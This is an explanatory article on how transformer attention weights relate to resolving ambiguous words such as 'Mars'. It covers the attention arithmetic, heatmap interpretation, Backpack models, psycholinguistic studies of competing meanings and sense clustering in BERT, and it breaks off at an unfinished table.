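# What attention weights show about how a transformer resolves an ambiguous word

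## Ambiguous words and how attention is computed

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, such as GPT, Claude and Llama. As it processes a text, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position in the text draws on each other position. Researchers and teachers often display these weights as a shaded grid, and people commonly read the grid as a picture of how the model interpreted the sentence, especially when a word is ambiguous. In "The rover reached Mars", for example, "Mars" means the planet and not the chocolate bar. If the grid has a dark square where the row for "Mars" crosses the column for "rover", a reader might conclude that "rover" determined which meaning the model used. Judging whether that is right requires some linguistics and arithmetic.

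### Words with several senses

A word form is lexically ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. Each meaning is a sense, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as a discrete representation of one aspect of what a word means. A reader can usually tell which sense the writer intended from one or more surrounding words, called cues. In the Mars sentence, the cue is "rover".

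In homonymy, two unrelated meanings share a form by accident. A "match" is a stick for lighting fires or a sporting contest, and a "bat" is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Polysemy is when a word has several related senses, as when "school" refers to a building, an administration or a sports team, or when a river has a "mouth" by analogy with a face. These examples come from *Polysemy*, a survey by Haber and Poesio (2024) of work in linguistics, psychology and computing. They cite one estimate that about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings and another that 40% of frequent words are polysemous, though some scholars think nearly every content word is. Jurafsky and Martin, however, use "polysemy" for any word with several senses, related or not.

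Mars the planet and Mars the chocolate bar are homonyms, since the bar is named after the family that founded the company. But the planet is named after the Roman god, so those two senses are related, as are the company and its product. The word "Mars" therefore shows both homonymy and polysemy. Haber and Poesio point out more generally that these labels properly describe pairs of senses, not whole words.

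The line between homonymy and polysemy is not sharp. Whether two senses are related is partly a matter of judgement, and word history does not settle it, because nobody can say how far back to look. One practical test is to force two uses of a word into a single phrase. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?", whose oddness suggests that "serve" has two senses. "Mars has two moons and a layer of caramel" is odd in the same way. Haber and Poesio report that human annotators separate polysemous senses less consistently than homonymous ones. This matters because experiments on language models usually need people to say which sense is correct. Everybody will agree on whether "Mars" means the planet or the chocolate bar, but they may disagree on whether "school" means the building or the institution. A model that fails to separate those two senses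 of "school" may not be making a mistake.

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the right sense of a word in context from a fixed list. Dictionaries supply such lists; WordNet, a large database of English senses, has eight for the noun "bass". A language model does not receive such a list as input, and whether anything inside it plays the same part is a separate question.

### From a fixed vector to a contextual one

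Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin note that most English tokens roughly match words, often with a space attached, while words in other languages are split into more pieces, as in a German title whose 12 words become 27 tokens. In the Mars example, each of the four words counts as one token.

A transformer has one starting vector for each token in its vocabulary. This vector is a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer) that stays fixed after training, so "Mars" starts from the same numbers in an article about space probes as in one about vending machines. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How context enters* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which has one vector for both rivers and mortgages. The original transformer adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, but this carries no information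 about neighbouring words. The model therefore has to distinguish the planet from the chocolate bar in later computation.

A transformer adds context through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After some layers, the stream at "Mars" also reflects the rest of the sentence, which makes it a contextual vector. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a walk "along the pond" past trees "along the bank", where the contextual vector for "bank" can carry the influence of "pond", several words earlier.

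A layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron; many authors write "feedforward network" for the same thing.) Slightly simplified from the notation in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one layer does this at position i:

yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(xᵢ and the vectors at the other available positions)

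zᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i when the layer begins, yᵢ is the stream after attention, and zᵢ is the stream after the MLP. The next layer uses zᵢ as its xᵢ. Most models also normalise the vector before attention and before the MLP to keep its values in a steady range. This operation also uses only the vector at that position.

The attention line takes in vectors from several positions, while the MLP line takes in one vector and applies the same function at every position in the layer. In the original transformer, that function expands the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. An MLP can therefore rework what the "Mars" position already holds, but any information from "rover" must have arrived there through attention, at this layer or an earlier one. This is a good reason to look at attention when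 asking how a model tells the two senses apart, but the attention weights may not fully explain it, since the MLPs process that information after it arrives.

### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from some positions to others. All heads perform the same calculation with different learned numbers. The calculation below follows *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, and uses the position-by-position notation from an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

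Take one head and one position i, here the position of "Mars". The head first multiplies the residual stream by three matrices of learned numbers:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

The query vector qᵢ represents position i as the receiver of information. The index j runs over every position that i may draw on, including i itself. Each of these positions has a key vector kⱼ, which is compared with the query, and a value vector vⱼ, which contains the information the head passes along. In the original transformer, queries, keys and values have 64 entries each, compared with 512 in the stream, so a head works with only part of the information a position holds. Each head has its own three matrices, which are the same for every position and every sentence.

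Next the head compares the query with each key:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large and positive when the vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. Here dₖ, the number of entries in each query and key vector, is 64, so the divisor √dₖ is 8. The result sᵢⱼ is the attention score.

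If the entries of both vectors are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With 64 entries, its typical size is about 8, and this grows with more entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large values push the next step into a range where training is very slow. Dividing by √dₖ brings the typical size back to about 1.

The next step, the softmax, turns the scores into shares:

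αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Here exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s, and the denominator sums over all the positions m that position i may draw on. The result, αᵢⱼ, is the attention weight. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one receiving position add up to 1.

Last, the head mixes the value vectors in those proportions and converts the mixture back to the width of the stream:

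headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ,  aᵢ = headᵢW_O

W_O is a fourth learned matrix and aᵢ is what this head adds to the residual stream at position i. Papers usually pack the whole procedure into one line, stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The superscript T means that the rows of K become columns, so QKᵀ is a square table containing the dot product of every query with every key.

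Suppose one head, at the position of "Mars", computes scores of 0, 2, 1 and 1 for the four tokens. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| rover | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| reached | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Mars | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

The third column adds up to 13.83, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights. "The" has a score of 0 but still gets a weight of 7%, because the softmax of a finite score is never exactly zero. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 10, 12, 11 and 11 would give the same four weights. Each additional point multiplies a token's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. Without the scaling, "rover" would get a weight of more than 0.999, because with dₖ at 64 the raw dot products are 0, 16, 8 and 8.

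The head's output at "Mars" is then the sum of 0.07 times the value vector of "The", 0.53 times that of "rover", 0.20 times that of "reached" and 0.20 times that of "Mars" itself, passed through W_O. Nearly half of the weight in this blend belongs to tokens other than "rover". The University of New Mexico page warns against the common picture of attention as a spotlight because the output is a blend. The weights are also only one factor in each token's contribution, because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

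### Left-to-right and two-way models

The positions a head can attend to depend on the model. In a left-to-right model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Jurafsky and Martin place GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral in this group, and left-to-right models are the most common language models in use. They have this restriction because their task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. A mask enforces it by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly 0.

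BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known two-way model. Jurafsky and Martin show that its attention formula is the one above without the mask, so every position can draw on the whole text. Next-word prediction would be trivial for BERT because the next word is already in its input. Its training instead picks 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and requires the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT produces contextual vectors rather than text, and people use those vectors for tasks such as classification.

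Whether a model reads in both directions or only left to right makes little difference at the last word of "The rover reached Mars", because every other word comes before it. It makes a large difference at the first word of "Mars is where the rover landed". In BERT, the position of "Mars" can attend directly to "rover". In a left-to-right model, that position can attend only to itself, in every head and at every layer, so its vector is the same whether the text goes on to mention a rover or a lunchbox. The cue can have an effect only at a later position, where a head can attend to both words. A finding about how BERT treats an ambiguous word therefore does not automatically hold for a chatbot, especially when the cue comes after the word.

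### The heatmap and its appeal

A heatmap of one head has a row for each receiving position and a column for each position it draws on, with darker squares for larger weights. The invented row for "Mars" looks like this:

| | The | rover | reached | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mars** | ░ 0.07 | █ 0.53 | ▒ 0.20 | ▒ 0.20 |

In a left-to-right model, the filled part of the grid is a triangle, since the squares for later tokens are empty. The top row has a single filled square, "The" with "The", which is always as dark as the scale allows because a single score becomes a weight of 1 whatever its value. Some of the darkest shading on the grid therefore comes from how the weights are calculated, and would appear even if the model's matrices contained random numbers.

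People take the row for "Mars" as an explanation partly because it matches what they already believed. Its darkest square is the one for "rover", the word they would probably point to if asked how they know that this Mars is the planet. The labels on the grid are also ordinary words, and the weights look like percentages of importance.

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and their appendix includes pictures of this sort for single words. In one, many heads link "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase. In another, two heads have sharp weights for "its", and the caption describes them as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a pronoun refers to. Jurafsky and Martin print a simplified picture for "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road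 because it was too tired", with dark squares at "chicken" and "road". They call this result sensible because the pronoun could still refer to either at that point in the sentence. These readings are all plausible, but the evidence offered for them is that the patterns match what a person would expect to find.

A single grid is also a very small part of a model. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads per attention layer. They reasoned that a single head has to average over everything it draws on, which blurs different kinds of information together. A version with one head scored 24.9 on their translation benchmark, against 25.8 for the version with eight. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 grids for each sentence, and some models in use have 96 layers or more. One head gives "rover" a weight of 0.53, but the next may give almost all its weight to "reached", and both add their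 output to the same stream. From the second layer on, the column headed "rover" no longer represents the word alone, because the vector at that position already includes information from neighbouring words.

The New Mexico page explains how its makers chose which of the many grids to show. They used BERT because the commercial chatbots do not expose their weights, and they searched its 144 grids for heads in which particular pairs of words had the strongest and most interpretable connection. They had considered labelling one head "verb to object", but on closer inspection it was attending to the next token, which happened to be the object in the sentence shown.

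## What it could mean for senses to compete for attention

Someone looking at a heatmap for "The rover reached Mars" might say that the planet sense outweighs the candy sense, or that the two senses compete for attention and the planet sense wins. These descriptions don't specify what is competing or for what, although a head does compute weights, and some of them do fall when others rise. The table lists and names five possibilities. A feature is a direction in a model's vectors that stands for something recognisable, such as "planets".

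| Reading | What competes | What it competes for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sense shares | The planet sense and the candy sense | Attention weight |
| 2. Word shares | The words in the text | Attention weight |
| 3. Scoring | Planet and candy features at the position of "Mars" | Influence on the attention scores |
| 4. Features | Planet and candy features at the position of "Mars" | Strength in the contextual vector |
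| 5. Outputs | Possible next tokens | Probability |

The most literal reading, the sense-share reading, is wrong for a standard transformer. The word-share reading holds for every transformer, but for reasons unrelated to meaning. Experiments are needed to determine whether senses compete in scoring, features or outputs for a given model and word.

### Weights go to words

In the worked example, all the attention weight at "Mars" went to the four words of the sentence, leaving none for the senses "planet" and "chocolate bar". Both indices of an attention weight αᵢⱼ run over token positions, and the formula has no index for senses. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2024) describes self-attention as a vector-to-vector procedure, which takes in one vector for each word and returns a new vector for each. The heatmap has a column for "planet" only if that word is in the text,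 and the column then represents the word, not a sense of "Mars".

One could answer that the single column for "Mars" contains both senses. Suppose the residual stream at "Mars" is the sum of a planet part p, a candy part c and a remainder r. Leaving normalisation aside, "Mars" then contributes

α(p + c + r)W_V W_O = αpW_V W_O + αcW_V W_O + αrW_V W_O

where α is the weight on "Mars". The same α multiplies every part, so doubling it from 0.20 to 0.40 doubles the planet part and the candy part alike. The matrices W_V and W_O may pass on one part more strongly than the other, but they are the same for every sentence and cannot respond to "rover". Several heads with different matrices could shift the balance between them, though no single heatmap would show it.

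The sense-share reading is probably tempting because a similar reading works for pronouns. In the University of New Mexico page's example, "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big," the word "it" could refer to the trophy or the suitcase. Both words are in the text, so a head can divide its weight between them. The two meanings of "Mars" belong to one word with one column, so the weights can't be divided between them in the same way.

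Words do compete for weight, because the softmax shares sum to 1, but competing words can support the same sense. Suppose the sentence becomes "The orbiting rover reached Mars", "orbiting" counts as one token with a score of 2, and all the other scores stay the same. The sum of the exponentials rises from 13.83 to 21.22, and the weight on "rover" falls from 0.53 to 0.35. The case for the planet still becomes stronger, because "orbiting" and "rover" both support it and have a combined weight of 0.70.

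This trade-off between weights happens at every position, even for words with only one meaning, and would happen in a model with random matrices. A drop in the weight on "rover" therefore shows only that its score fell or another token's score rose, not that the planet sense became weaker.

### A model with several vectors for each word

A different type of language model comes closer to the sense-share reading. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word in the vocabulary several "sense vectors" (16 in most of their experiments) in place of one. A small network computes them from the word alone, so they are the same in every context. To represent position i, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words it can draw on:

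oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(wⱼ)ₗ

Here wⱼ is the word at position j, C(wⱼ)ₗ is its l-th sense vector, and αₗᵢⱼ is the weight on that vector. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applies the design to Chinese, states that no weight is negative. The next-token probabilities are softmax(Eᵀoᵢ), where E contains one vector for every word in the vocabulary. Because oᵢ is a weighted sum of sense vectors, multiplying a single sense vector by Eᵀ shows which words it makes more likely, and context changes only the weight on that vector.

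The weights have three indices, one of which, l, is for sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues normalise the weights separately for each value of l, so that they sum to 1 over the positions in the text. At the end of "The rover reached Mars" there would be 64 weights, in 16 groups of four. Vector 7 of "Mars" competes with vector 7 of "The", "rover" and "reached", but not with vector 3 of "Mars". All 16 vectors of "Mars" could therefore have weights near 1 at the same time, or near 0. For senses of one word to compete, the softmax would have to run over l instead of the position index, j.

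The vectors also do not correspond to dictionary senses. Hewitt and colleagues labelled some of them by looking at the words each one favours most:

| Vector | Their label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Next word piece | "pizza" favours "cutter"; "interest" favours "rate" |
| 7 | Proper noun associations | "Apple" favours "macOS" and "Siri"; "Messi" favours "Argentina" and "Barcelona" |
| 12 | Relatedness | "tasty" favours "delicious"; "quickly" favours "fast" |
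| 14 | Verb objects and noun modifiers | "build" favours "bridges" and "wall" |

"Apple" is ambiguous in much the same way as "Mars", since it could mean a fruit or a company. The words Hewitt and colleagues list for its vectors 7 and 12 all concern the company, so neither vector represents the fruit. The two vectors differ in the kind of prediction they help with. Hewitt and colleagues say that sense vectors are not like word senses and that they encode "predictive utility". They kept the name "sense vectors" because the vectors still split a word's possible uses into components that the model can combine differently in each context.

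In nouns for stereotypically gendered professions, such as "nurse" and "CEO", vector 10 favours the pronoun that fits the stereotype. Hewitt and colleagues measured this bias by taking the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" after prompts like "My CEO said that" and dividing the larger by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 would mean no bias. Setting vector 10 of the profession word to zero reduced the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best reduction for each profession brought it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the word's starting vector reduced the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The test was narrow, with one profession word in each prompt, but it supports the idea that a Backpack's sense vectors have predictable effects.

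A Backpack needed 170 million parameters to predict held-out web text about as well as a transformer with 124 million. It did better on a test of long-range context but worse on a test of English grammar. It also needed several vectors per word. In a shorter training run, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) fell from 38.6 with one vector per word to 26.0 with 16. Hewitt and colleagues did not train larger versions and did not know whether the design would scale.

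A Backpack also leaves the original puzzle unsolved, because a complete 124-million-parameter transformer computes its weights. Finding out why vector 7 of "Apple" received a large weight in some sentence still means looking inside an ordinary transformer. Hewitt and colleagues do not call Backpacks inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is.

### Competition among features and outputs

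In a standard transformer, sense features could affect where a head attends. If the stream at "Mars" is again p + c + r, its query is the sum of pW_Q, cW_Q and rW_Q, and its score for "rover" splits into three parts:

s = (pW_Q · k + cW_Q · k + rW_Q · k) / √dₖ

Here k is the key vector of "rover". In the worked example this score was 2. The planet part might contribute 2.5 and the candy part −0.5, so that the two features push the score in opposite directions. Or the remainder might contribute the whole 2, because the head responds to the subject of the verb and would behave the same way for "The rover reached camp". The weight is 0.53 in either case. Grindrod notes that the architecture doesn't restrict what a head responds to. Training determines that, and in theory some heads could specialise in telling homonyms apart.

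Features could also compete within the contextual vector. Once a head has brought information from "rover" to the position of "Mars", an MLP could strengthen the planet feature and weaken the candy feature, which would count as competition. But the planet feature could also grow while the candy feature stays the same, or the candy feature might never have been active at "Mars". In all three cases, the planet feature ends up stronger than the candy feature, so the final vector alone does not establish that one suppressed the other.

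Possible next tokens compete for probability by construction, as the word shares do, because a softmax makes their probabilities sum to 1. After "The rover reached Mars and entered its", a higher probability for "orbit" leaves less in total for all other tokens, including "wrapper". Whether the competing tokens divide by sense is an open question. Many do not, since a word like "and" can follow either sense of "Mars". Some interpretability researchers also describe mechanisms inside a model as competing to determine the next token. Features and outputs need separate tests, because *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that the vectors for two uses of a word become more similar again at the point where the predictions differ most.

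In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) study when a small language model switches from acceptable answers to harmful ones. They group outputs by concept into "basins", such as B for "the Earth is round" and D for "the Earth is flat", and represent each basin by an average vector. In the simplest version of their theory, an attention head forms a context vector c, which is the attention-weighted sum of what is already in the conversation. When the model samples with little randomness, its next output comes from the basin whose vector has the larger dot product with c.

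They illustrate this with invented two-dimensional vectors: A = (0.4, −0.3) for the user's prompt, B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). At first c is just A. Since A · B is 0.32 and A · D is 0.21, the model produces B. But B · D is 0.72 and B · B is 0.64, so each B in the conversation adds more support for D than for B. After enough Bs, the output switches to D and stays there, because D · D is 1.06, which is also greater than B · D.

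In this theory, attention weights go to items already in the conversation, so D receives none until the model has produced it. The basins B and D compete in the choice of output. This is closest to the output reading, except that whole statements compete rather than word senses.

Johnson and Huo tested the direction of tipping on six models, the largest of which has about 410 million parameters. They computed it from averaged vectors in the next-to-last layer and did not measure attention weights. The direction was the same in all six models for "Is the Earth flat?" and "Are vaccines dangerous?", but only three leaned clearly towards the bad output for "Is it fun to hurt people?", which the theory treats as a borderline case. For most individual model-prompt pairs, the confidence interval included zero, so the evidence is the agreement across models, some of which share training data. The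 tests did not involve ambiguous words, so the paper does not support the claim about Mars.

### Four difficult sentences

An attention weight alone does not show whether a word pushes the model towards a sense or away from it. "Not the candy but the planet Mars" names both senses, so their weights can be compared. Suppose a head at "Mars" gives 0.4 to "candy" and 0.2 to "planet". The larger weight on "candy" need not mean that the model has chosen the chocolate bar. Because "candy" comes after "not", its vector can already include the negation after the first layer, and the information passed from "candy" to "Mars" may help to rule the chocolate bar out.

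In a Backpack, "not" cannot change the vectors of "candy", which are fixed, or give them a negative weight. Hewitt and colleagues argue that adding vectors could still handle negation, though people often doubt it. They say the network that computes the weights could detect the negation and distribute the weights accordingly, as long as the text so far contains the vectors it needs. They did not test this on negated sentences.

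"The astronaut unwrapped a Mars" has conflicting cues. "Astronaut" suggests the planet, but "unwrapped" makes it almost certain that "Mars" means the chocolate bar. Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.5 to "astronaut" and 0.2 to "unwrapped". Suppose also that, per unit of weight, "astronaut" pushes the vector 1 step towards the planet and "unwrapped" pushes it 4 steps towards the bar. The result is 0.5 steps towards the planet and 0.8 towards the bar, so the bar wins even though "unwrapped" has less than half the weight of "astronaut". These numbers are invented but mathematically possible. Within a single head, the attention weights can therefore favour one sense while the balance between features favours the other.

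In "She mentioned Mars", no other word favours either sense of "Mars", but the softmax weights still add up to 1, and one square in the heatmap row will be the darkest. Any preference the model has for one sense must then come from the word's starting vector and from what the later layers do with it. The model could lean towards the planet because its training text mentioned the planet more often, or it could keep both possibilities open, and the heatmap would look much the same in either case.

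In "Mars melts in your pocket" and "Mars is where the rover landed", the cue comes after "Mars", so a left-to-right model can't use it in the vector there. If features for the two senses compete in that vector, the cue can't affect the outcome. In the first sentence, predictions from "pocket" onwards can still favour the chocolate bar, and the vector at any later mention of "Mars" can use the cue too. Looking only at the vector for the first "Mars" could suggest that the model failed to resolve the word, when it may have done so a few tokens later.

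### Competing meanings in human listeners

People have trouble with late cues too. *Accent modulates access to word meaning* gives the example "He noticed the BARK from the old TREE". According to the paper, when the context is neutral, listeners and readers assume the more common meaning (here, the noise a dog makes) and may need some effort to reinterpret the word when they reach "tree". The less common meaning takes extra time even in ordinary reading. Parker, Taylor and Rodd note in *Readers Use Recent Experiences With Word Meanings* that when a sentence requires the rarer meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "boxer" for the dog, readers look longer at it than at a matched control word.

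Well before transformers existed, psychologists had established the idea that meanings compete. In an experiment that Swinney published in 1979, people listened to sentences whose context strongly favoured one meaning of an ambiguous word, while deciding whether strings of letters on a screen were words. People make this decision faster if something has just brought a related meaning to mind, an effect called priming. When the letters appeared at the end of the ambiguous word, people were faster for words related to either meaning. Four syllables later, they were faster only for words related to the meaning that suited the context.

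One objection was that Swinney's words had two about equally common meanings, so each listener might have tried only one, with both seeming active only in the average across listeners. Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, therefore chose 16 words with one dominant meaning, which on average 89% of people in a pretest had thought of first. Both meanings again produced priming straight after the word, whichever one the sentence favoured, but 1.5 seconds later only the fitting one did. If listeners tried the common meaning first and stopped once it fit, the rare meaning would have stayed inactive when the sentence favoured the common one. Onifer and Swinney concluded that listeners briefly access every meaning regardless of context, and that context selects among them afterwards.

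On that account, context acts as a filter, and the meanings need not compete. In *Hitting the Right Pitch*, St. John argues instead that context gives the fitting meaning a head start, which grows as the meanings compete until the other is suppressed. After a sentence about a janitor who found roaches and other "bugs", the word "ant" should then have an advantage over "spy" immediately, not only after a delay. Most individual experiments had found no significant difference that early, and researchers had taken this as support for equal access. St. John combined 18 such tests from seven studies and found that the fitting meaning was significantly more active from the start (p = .01). The average effect was 0.5 standard deviations, but two of the tests contribute more than half of it, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

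Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2001), in *For Better or Worse*, also trained a neural network in which meanings compete. It had 100 units for a word's spelling and 200 for its meaning, each either on or off. An ambiguous word had one spelling pattern and two unrelated meaning patterns. To test the network, they presented the spelling, set the meaning units at random, and updated the units one by one until nothing changed. Each learned meaning had an attractor basin, a set of nearby patterns that settle into it. In the best conditions, the network reached one of the two correct meanings for 98% of ambiguous words. Where it got more than 90% right, it settled 11% to 41% faster on unambiguous words, because an ambiguous word's two meanings both pulled on the same starting pattern. Earlier networks of this kind had often got stuck in "blend states", mixtures of the two meanings that might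 resemble neither.

People show a similar delay for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bark", but they recognise words with many related senses, such as "twist", faster than unambiguous ones. Rodd and colleagues attribute this to the related senses sharing one wide valley, which is easier to enter. Their first attempt to reproduce the advantage failed because they treated related senses as random variation around a core meaning, which slowed the network down. They argued that real senses do not vary at random, since the senses of "twist" differ in whether they involve pain, but none of them involves having legs.

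Rodd's *Settling Into Semantic Space* (2020) later developed the same picture into a general account of how people understand words, in which familiar meanings are stable states and many kinds of cue can steer the settling process. In all of this work, patterns of meaning compete, which makes it a precursor of the feature reading. None of it involves dividing weight among the words in a sentence. The mechanism also differs from a transformer's. These networks update the same units until they settle, whereas a transformer passes each position through a fixed number of layers and then produces its prediction, whether or not one sense has won.

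Not everyone accepts that a word has separate senses that could compete, even for people. *Opposing Effects of Semantic Diversity in Lexical and Semantic Relatedness Decisions* describes a view of polysemy in which a word does not have "a discrete number of competing senses". On this view, a word's meaning varies gradually with the contexts people use it in, and dictionary entries divide a continuous range of meaning. This challenges the idea of competing senses more seriously for "school" or "twist" than for "Mars", because hardly anyone would place the planet and the chocolate bar on a continuum.

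## Whether the model holds separate senses to choose between

Two senses can compete only if the model represents them separately. Any vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways, so splitting the residual stream at "Mars" into a planet part, a candy part and a remainder does not show that the model represents the two senses separately. The split is informative only if each part changes as a unit with the word's meaning, so that the planet part is strong when "Mars" means the planet and weak when it means the chocolate bar.

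### One starting vector for every sense

"Mars" has one fixed starting vector for both senses. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that older language systems that had only fixed vectors merge a word's senses into one point, weighted by how often each sense occurs in the training text. If the same holds for a transformer's starting vectors, "Mars" probably begins closer to the planet sense.

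Grindrod lists the words whose starting vectors in BERT are most similar to that of "rock". "Metal" and "pop" come after "rocks" and "stone", and "punk", "boulder" and "cliff" are equally close further down. The single vector for "rock" therefore resembles those of both musical and geological words. It could contain two meanings that later layers can separate, or a blend that lies between them. Grindrod cites a 2019 experiment by Yaghoobzadeh and others in which a classifier could detect whether a word was ambiguous from a single fixed vector. This favours two separable meanings, but the vectors came from older systems, not a transformer.

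A starting vector might also be a placeholder that contains no meaning, with all the meaning added in later layers. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a variant of BERT. They sorted its 50,265 starting vectors into 200 clusters with k-means, a method that puts each vector in the cluster whose average is nearest. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols, word pieces or very few tokens, and listed 67 others whose tokens seemed related in meaning. One has "spacecraft", "galaxies" and "solar" near its centre, and another has "foods", "delicious" and "snacks".

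Grindrod and Grindrod based these labels on their own reading of the clusters, so they added a statistical test. Psychologists have collected ratings of how pleasant, concrete or taboo thousands of words are, how much a word's form resembles its meaning, and at what age people learn it. For each cluster, Grindrod and Grindrod compared the spread of ratings with the spread in 100,000 random draws of the same size. On at least one of the five measures, 73 clusters had a spread that would almost never occur by chance. Concreteness accounted for 60 of them and taboo for only 6, and they discounted two of those 6 because each had a single rated word.

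These results make the placeholder idea very unlikely. They do not show that the vectors represent senses separately, because k-means assigns each vector to exactly one cluster, however many meanings it contains. RoBERTa also has separate vectors for the capitalised and lower-case forms of many words, which could help it distinguish Apple the company from the fruit before any attention, though this doesn't help with "Mars", which is capitalised in both senses.

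### Sense clusters in BERT

Early studies of BERT found that a word's contextual vectors differ by sense. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, took the word's contextual vector from each, and projected the vectors onto a two-dimensional map. The map for "die" had three well-separated clusters, each for a different meaning. Within one cluster, the sentences were roughly ordered by how many people died.

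Plotting 768-dimensional vectors on a two-dimensional map can create or hide gaps between them, so Coenen and colleagues also tested the full vectors. Using a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word, they averaged the vectors for each sense and assigned new occurrences to the nearest average. This method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.1 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense.

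The labels may partly explain why that gain is modest. They came from WordNet, which separates two senses of "star" that differ only in whether people can see the celestial body at night. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, cite an estimate that people reach only about 80% on distinctions this fine. They therefore built an easier test from Wikipedia, using 20 nouns that each have two to five clearly different senses. The same nearest-average method, applied to a larger BERT, chose the right sense 95.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for always guessing the most common sense. It reached 99.2% on "apple" (the company or the fruit), the closest case to "Mars", which suggests that even early transformers could tell such senses apart. On "club" it scored 85.1%, close to the 86% that people scored.

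Both tests relied on human labels to find the average for each sense. Marques and colleagues distinguish between differences that a researcher can decode with labels and those that already dominate the arrangement of the vectors. They report that Mosolova and others (2025) tried to recover senses without labels and found no clustering method that beat putting all of a word's occurrences into one group. This is weaker evidence against separate senses than it seems, because Mosolova and others wanted realistic sense frequencies, and a single group is mostly right when one sense accounts for most uses of a word. Still, the clear clusters on the map for "die" may not be typical.

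Vectors can also lie partway between two senses. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses and joined each pair with "and". In BERT's final layer, the share of words whose vectors were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead had no such effect. In "The rover reached Mars and the child unwrapped a Mars", each "Mars" would presumably move a little towards the other. Most words stayed closer to the correct sense, so the vectors shifted by degrees rather than switching from one sense to the other.

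### Word form and word meaning

How much of a contextual vector concerns the sense at all? Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined MLP neurons, the individual numbers in the expanded vector inside an MLP. They measured how similar the neurons' activity was for four kinds of sentence pair, using 407 ambiguous words and their synonyms:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
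|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | S₁ | S₂ |
| **Different word** | S₃ | S₄ |

If meaning mattered more than form, two synonyms would have more similar activity than two senses of one word, and S₃ would exceed S₂. In all nine models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, S₂ was higher. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap as a share of the full range:

R = (S₂ − S₃) / (S₁ − S₄)

R is positive when form matters more and negative when meaning does. In GPT-2, a small left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Meaning therefore matters more relative to form in the last layer than in the first, but still less than form does. For "Mars", this suggests that much of the activity belongs to the remainder, which the planet and the chocolate bar share, and that the planet and candy parts are comparatively small.

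In most layers, fewer than 1% of neurons responded very differently to a word's two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa disabled these neurons in GPT-2 by replacing each one's activity with its average, and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of other neurons. The numbers below are changes in perplexity, so a positive number means worse predictions.

| Neurons disabled | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
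|---|---|---|
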